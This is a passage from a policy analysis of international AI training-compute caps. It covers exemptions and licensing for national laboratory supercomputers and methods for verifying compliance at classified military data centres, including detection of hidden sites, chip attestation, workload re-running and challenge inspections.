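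Solstice is different because scientists will use the Argonne machines to train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*. A frontier reasoning model is general almost by definition, and a cap is meant to limit the training of such models. Nvidia also lists security among the uses of Solstice. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* notes that the builders gave no completion date when they announced Solstice, so there is still time to decide what to do about it.

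The weapons laboratories are buying AI hardware too. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, plans two new machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (NNSA (2026)). Mission is for classified work and Vision is for open research. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted several AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, the same number as in the worked example.

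Traditional supercomputing has slowed down. Only 27 machines in the November ranking were new, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. If this continues, a cap could restrict a growing share of government computing.

### Why the same hardware can do both

A simulation uses known equations to calculate what happens next in many small steps. Each step uses the results of the last, so small rounding errors can build up and ruin the answer. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number keeps only about three. Suppose a program starts at 1 and adds 0.0001 ten thousand times. With 64-bit numbers it gets 2, but with 16-bit numbers it stays at 1 because rounding erases each addition.

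Training tolerates much more rounding because the software estimates each adjustment to the model from a small sample of data, so the estimate is already noisy. A little more error does no harm if the errors don't all point the same way. Developers still usually keep the running totals at 32 bits to avoid the problem in the example.

Both jobs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers and need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so one machine can do both, though not equally well. LineShine is more than twice as fast as JUPITER at 64 bits but no faster on the mixed test, because JUPITER uses Nvidia chips designed for AI. Those chips are also getting more specialised. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64, and Blackwell chips are more than 50 times faster.

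The main difference between a warhead simulation and AI training is that the simulation produces data about a warhead, while training produces a model that its owner can copy and use for something else. Scher and colleagues base their definition of training on this difference, counting a computation as training only if it adjusts the parameters of an AI system.

### Exempting the laboratories

The laboratories would lose nothing under an exemption. Governments would also avoid arguing over what counts as simulation, which might be enough to get the exemption into a treaty.

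But exempting government supercomputers would severely weaken the cap. If Solstice were exempt, it could train about 3,000 models a year at the limit in the draft treaty, or three a year at Aguirre's higher limit. China would expect the same exemption for its supercomputer in Shenzhen, and a government could use an exempt machine to secretly build a general agent for its army.

It's also hard to write an exemption that covers only the laboratories. Exempting "supercomputers" would be far too broad, since the sixth-fastest machine in the June ranking belongs to the Italian oil company Eni, and the seventh belongs to Microsoft's cloud business and runs on H100s. An exemption for "government bodies" might be too narrow, because private contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne. For the same reason,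 Aguirre's initial request to companies would arguably apply to these laboratories too.

Companies could benefit from an exemption too. When the Energy Department announced its partnership with AMD on the Lux supercomputer in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the department and the companies would share the computing power. If the exemption depended on where the machine was, a company could use its share to train a model it couldn't legally train on its own machines.

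### Capping only their AI training

A laboratory could instead run unlimited simulations but obey the same training limit as everyone else. The rule would have to be worded carefully to cap only training. If it mistakenly capped all computation, El Capitan would pass 10²⁴ operations in about six days of 64-bit work at its benchmark speed, and the weapons laboratory would have to stop simulating.

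The amount of science the laboratories would lose depends on the cap. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips, using roughly 10²² FLOP. Under the draft treaty, a laboratory could build a similar model with little or no supervision. ESM3, a protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be just over the treaty's limit. Aguirre's cap is almost a thousand times the compute used for ESM3, so it would leave plenty of room for narrow scientific models like these.

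The draft treaty's approval rules might annoy scientists more than its ban. Solstice would pass the 10²² threshold in under two minutes, so almost any serious training on it would need advance permission. The laboratory would have to submit all its code, give the treaty's technical body supervised access to its data, and use only approved methods. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would also have to agree in writing. A fusion researcher could accept these conditions, but a weapons laboratory that wanted to train a model on warhead designs probably couldn't, whatever special arrangements inspectors made for classified sites.

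The main risk to the cap is that a laboratory could pass off training as simulation. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict the numerical precision of chips to tell AI from other work. If El Capitan could use only 64-bit numbers, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take six days instead of 17 hours, a useful delay that would do little to prevent training. Such a rule would also hurt honest users. According to TOP500, mathematicians can now get 64-bit accuracy while doing much of the work with shorter numbers, which makes the benchmark calculation on El Capitan more than nine times faster.

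The draft's other method, slowing the connections between chips, would be worse for a weapons laboratory. It prevents training but still allows people to run existing models. It would also severely slow most large simulations, because each chip simulates one part of an explosion and has to exchange results with other chips constantly.

Projects that combine simulation and AI raise an accounting problem. Aguirre counts the computing that goes into preparing training data. If El Capitan simulated fusion plasmas for 90 days at its benchmark speed, and engineers then trained a model on the results, the simulation alone would add about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to the model's total. That is 1.4% of Aguirre's cap but 14 times the limit in the draft treaty, which appears to count only the training itself. A legislature that combined Aguirre's accounting with the lower limit would unintentionally ban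 a lot of ordinary science.

### Licensing named projects

A government could also keep the cap and license particular projects to exceed it. The draft treaty would let its technical body authorise exceptions in this way, though the United States and China could each veto one.

A sensible licence would specify the task, the data, the machine and a FLOP budget. For example, a laboratory that wanted to build its own version of the protein model ESM3 might get permission for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Solstice supercomputer could perform in an afternoon.

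The laboratories would mainly face delay and paperwork. Probably few of the 297 Genesis projects would need a licence, since most are unlikely to use anything near 10²⁴ FLOP in training. Classified projects would be much harder to license, because a project's name and the size of its budget might reveal more than a weapons laboratory wants a rival to know, and the draft treaty would give that rival a veto.

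The danger for the cap is that licences become routine. If the Energy Department licensed its own laboratories, it would have strong reason to approve them, especially while it is trying to double scientific productivity. The Chinese veto would be a much better safeguard, though American officials would hate it. An independent regulator with a published limit on the total FLOP it may license each year would be a weaker substitute.

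I think the best arrangement is a cap on AI training with licences only for narrow models. It would allow nearly all the simulation and most of the AI projects in the Genesis Mission, but not the frontier reasoning models planned for Solstice. I don't see how it could allow those, because a model that can read any paper, write any code and plan any experiment could also plan a cyberattack, even if its operators promised to use it for open science.

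Science would lose something under the cap, but less than it might seem, because the draft treaty would let the laboratories keep using existing general models, and Solstice could run them for thousands of researchers at once.

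## How could AI limits be checked at classified sites?

Foreign inspectors would probably find a very large secret AI data centre and miss a small one. At a site the government has declared, they could count the chips and confirm that they are switched off. They would find it much harder to show that a working military computer isn't training a forbidden model without learning what the computer is being used for, and engineers haven't finished most of the technology for that. Even good technology would be of little use if the suspected country could refuse the inspection, as the United States and China both could under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

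*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellite surveillance, from those that need its approval and those that depend on rules about advanced hardware. Armies are the least likely to give approval, so a plan that covers them has to rely as much as possible on the other methods.

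### Finding sites that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar result for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Most are detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the chances of detection fall sharply below that. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. The estimate for hidden sites is the relevant one for a military project, since a state that broke a treaty would surely try to conceal it. They rate the detection methods without giving percentages, and their 10,000 figure comes from a single open study. Intelligence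 agencies may be able to detect smaller or better-hidden sites.

The table shows Scher and colleagues' estimates and how long a hidden site would take to reach their training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The times assume 16-bit training at 40% of the chips' full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
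| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably easy | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Getting difficult | 290 days | 800 years |

Aguirre's cap is much easier to police than the lower limit. A secret site would need about 80,000 chips to break his cap within a year, and that many chips are hard to hide. A site with 1,000 chips could break the lower limit in a month, and other countries might never notice.

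The lower limit has a wider safety margin, though. Some downloadable models already exceed it, so a single small breach wouldn't give an army anything very new. A state that wanted a much stronger model would probably need a bigger site. This reasoning gets weaker as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, a site with 10,000 chips could do after two years what used to take 90,000.

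#### Satellites and electricity

A site with 10,000 chips has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

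Electricity records can also reveal a large, steady load, but they don't show what it is for. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, as well as cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre. A military base is harder to check because it has plausible reasons to use a lot of power and keep visitors out. A government can also ban surveillance flights over the base, though it can't do much about satellites.

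#### Chip sales

Sales records are better at showing who owns AI chips than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million to their owners, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, though these chips are probably scattered among many owners.

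Armies often buy the same chips as everyone else, so Scher and colleagues expect most classified programmes to show up in supply-chain records. Smuggling makes those records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. This would be harder in a country building its own supply chain, as China is. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors out of their analysis, so it doesn't cover a machine like LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with no AI accelerators.

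Weak methods can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, electricity records and sales records each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government careful enough to defeat one method would also prepare for the others.

#### People who talk

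Whistleblowers offer the best chance of finding small sites. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign verifiers for sites of any size, but give satellites that rating only for sites with at least 10,000 chips.

A bigger project is also more likely to leak. If each worker had a 1-in-200 chance of reporting it each year, a project with 500 workers would have a 92% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 would have a 22% chance. These figures are optimistic because secret projects choose discreet people and intimidate them into silence. Even the huge Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for about 15 years before a senior defector exposed it.

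The draft treaty would require members to protect anyone, including public officials and contractors, who reported hidden chips or forbidden training in good faith, and to offer them and their families asylum. Informants could report to the treaty's technical body or directly to another member. An American intelligence officer could therefore tell the Chinese government about an undeclared data centre in Virginia, and the United States would have promised not to prosecute. Security agencies would strongly oppose this provision. But reporting only to the officer's own government would be useless if that government had ordered the project.

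A ban on research is harder to check than a cap on training, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 promising mechanisms, including some for identifying covert projects. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and putting auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. If several dozen of those critical staff left for government jobs they couldn't discuss, a rival's spies would probably notice.

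Many plans mainly cover chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and list no measure in Aguirre's for finding hidden sites. His proposal relies more on controls built into chips. This is a serious gap if the most likely cheater is a state, since a state can keep old chips that lack those controls.

### Checking a declared site without learning its secrets

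At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are computing. A weapons laboratory would have to keep its warhead designs secret from the inspectors while showing them that it wasn't training a forbidden model.

Arms-control inspectors use a compromise called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the inspected state must give enough access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive installations and unrelated secrets. It can offer less than full access if it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance another way. The convention's detailed rules let staff remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.

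Logging off the computers would ruin an AI inspection, because the evidence in a data centre is on the same chips as the secrets. Chemical inspectors lose little when computers are logged off, since they mainly examine tanks, pipes and samples.

Inspecting nuclear warheads poses a similar problem. Inspectors can confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment of this kind between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype, but no treaty has put one into regular use.

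The host worries that the inspection device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. They can reduce both risks by designing the device together and building several copies, so that the inspector can choose one at random to use and another to take apart.

An AI version would read a site's measurements and report only whether any training had exceeded the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes possible sources of information for such a system. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people. But engineers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies, and Baker and colleagues say the research needs significant progress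 before states can rely on them.

#### Measuring from outside the chip

During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which creates much more traffic between them than running a finished model does. Meters on the power and network cables could therefore help inspectors tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, without reading any of the data.

Slower cables would block large-scale training but suit an intelligence service that only wanted to translate intercepts or search them for patterns. The service would run finished models on secret data, and inspectors would need to check the cabling rather than the data. At a nuclear weapons laboratory, slower cables would hamper simulations, and even traffic meters would be a problem because simulation traffic may look like training.

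#### Letting the chip report on itself

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running. An inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. Nvidia's H100 can already do a version of this, mainly to reassure customers who rent computers in the cloud. The statement identifies the software but doesn't show how much training the chip has done.

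The chip's owner is also a more dangerous opponent in this case, because a government could take the chip to a well-equipped laboratory and try to extract the key. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state that was secretly cheating, and they weren't aware of significant progress since. The designer's nationality would also be a problem, since the Chinese army would hardly trust a monitor designed by Nvidia, nor would the Pentagon trust one from Huawei.

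#### Re-running the work

Inspectors can also check the log a site keeps of everything its chips do. They pick pieces of the log at random, repeat the calculations on a computer they trust, and see whether the results match. They have to allow for tiny differences, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order.

Random checks of a site's log work well if much of the log is false. If 5% of it is, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of including a false part. But a large site can finish a forbidden run quickly. A site with 100,000 H100s needs only 7 hours, or 0.08% of a year, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would need about 3,700 checks for the same 95% chance of catching the run.

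That many checks would be practical if each one covered a single chip for one minute, since they would take only about 60 chip-hours in total, but not if each one led to a dispute with a security officer. At a classified site, the trusted computer would have to stay inside the building and report to the inspectors only whether the results matched.

#### What works today

Researchers have suggested many other methods, which Scher (2024) surveyed with state-involved projects in mind in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred measures in the later version. Most of the methods that already work are among the oldest. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear installations, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's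 tools for lessons that AI inspectors could use.

| Method | What exists | What a military site would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In daily use at nuclear sites | Consent to have foreigners inside |
| Switching the chips off | Works now | An owner willing to lose the use of them |
| Power and network meters | Ordinary instruments | Proof that they can recognise training when the host is trying to disguise it |
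| Attestation | Basic features on some chips | Protection against a state that owns the chip |
| Re-running workloads | Published methods and small experiments | A trusted computer cleared for secret data |
| Information barriers | Prototypes for nuclear warheads | An AI version that both sides trust |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds workable approaches to verification even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about its difficulty. Harack and colleagues expect severe political trouble with detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. A training cap largely avoids that trouble, because inspectors would visit data centres and wouldn't have to open up drones or missiles. A later article, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Harack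 is probably right about the direction of the research, but an army can't accept inspections today based on tools that may be ready in a few years.

### The draft treaty's terms for military data centres

Under Article VII(5) of Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would choose how to check a site based on how likely it was to do AI work and how much it mattered to national security. A sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and tighter security for those admitted.

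Armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of large computers that have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors would still have to confirm that these computers weren't being used for anything forbidden. This isn't an exemption, because the army's training limit would be the same as everyone else's.

The most secretive sites would depend on automated checks, which are unfinished and less mature than the other methods. Scher and colleagues say inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because current technology probably has flaws that an owner could exploit.

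Article VII(3) of the draft could close this gap. Under it, if the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the AI hardware must be switched off and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. An army that refused to admit inspectors before the automated tools were ready would then have to do without its AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort.

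The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. If the technical body ordered an American weapons laboratory to switch off its AI hardware, the United States could apparently veto the order, while France or India couldn't veto a similar order to one of their own laboratories. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might damage the agreement if members thought them unfair, and this unequal veto power would be hard to defend.

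Inspectors could stay outside the most secret buildings, as they did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let them weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving former missile plants. Measuring power, heat and network traffic around a data centre would give them some clues, but checking what leaves the site would be far less useful than it was at a missile plant, because a trained model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

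### Who can stop a challenge inspection?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another member's request. Inspectors would use it when satellites or informants pointed to a hidden data centre. The visit wouldn't have to reveal many secrets, because having more than sixteen H100s at an undeclared site would already break the draft treaty. Inspectors could count the chips without learning what they had computed.

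Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed who decides.

| | Draft AI treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any member | Any member |
| Decision | Goes ahead only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours |
| Suspect's vote | Counts, if the suspect is on the council | Doesn't count |
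| Inspectors | Both the suspect and the accuser must approve them | The director-general chooses them |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | At least 12 hours' notice before they enter the country, then up to 108 hours to get into the site |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each member's territory | None |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the suspect may vote. The AI council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could stop an inspection alone, even of its own sites or an ally's. The suspect would also have to approve the inspectors, so it could probably delay a visit even after agreeing to it.

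The draft sets a stricter time limit than the chemical convention. A day is long enough to wipe a disk but not to remove thousands of chips, especially since officials from another member could search vehicles leaving the site.

Inspectors limited to 20 visits a year could easily miss a secret project. If spies had narrowed it down to 100 equally likely buildings, visiting 20 of them would give a 20% chance of finding it that year. Success would depend far more on good intelligence than on the number of visits.

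The draft includes a veto because neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty that lets other countries send inspectors into its military bases against its will, and because a rival could use false accusations as an excuse to spy. If one side refused an inspection, the other would still learn something from the refusal. Each country would also run an independent verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned, so neither would have to rely on inspections alone.

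However, a refusal would leave the accuser to decide from its own intelligence whether to use force, as the draft allows. Inspections are supposed to settle suspicions before anyone considers bombing a data centre, but the veto removes them when two nuclear powers suspect each other.

Taking away the suspect's vote wouldn't be enough while the council had two members, since the accuser would then decide alone. It might be better to replace voting with a right to inspect. The New START treaty entitled the United States and Russia to up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces, without needing permission for each visit. Those inspections took place at declared bases, so extending the idea to suspected sites would be a big step. But with a limit of 20 inspections a year and managed access to protect unrelated secrets, a right to inspect would be more credible than a procedure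 that needs the suspect's agreement.

The two powers could also obstruct inspections by withholding money. The members of the Executive Council would pay for the AI treaty's regular budget, so at first all of it would come from Washington and Beijing. The OPCW, which carries out chemical weapons inspections, was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget on 23 November 2026, largely because the United States hadn't paid its dues. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The OPCW has 193 member states to share its costs, so an AI inspectorate with only two paying members would be in much worse trouble if one of them stopped paying.

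### A power that no member has used

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a real challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The OPCW has held practice inspections, and announced in August 2001 that it had completed one in the United States.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never asked for one. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have used the treaty's procedure instead.

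Sudan is the current test. The United States sanctioned it over chemical weapons, and Sudan set up its own committee to investigate, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. *The Washington Post* has since reported that the authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets. Experts called for an inquiry in September, and The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) points out that Sudan couldn't simply refuse a challenge inspection.

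Members have chosen a milder procedure so far. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 23 November that some of them had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. The OPCW has also offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports. Sudan sits on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that other African countries will fill the continent's seats from May 2027.

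Governments probably avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation. The accuser may have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim they cleared it. The accuser may also expect a challenge in return. These worries would be stronger between the United States and China, and the AI procedure would also require the suspect's consent.

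Routine inspections have a much better record. In the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet successor-state inspectors made hundreds of visits without anyone having to allege cheating. An AI treaty would probably benefit more from a fixed number of routine visits to military data centres each year than from a power to demand special inspections that its members were afraid to use.
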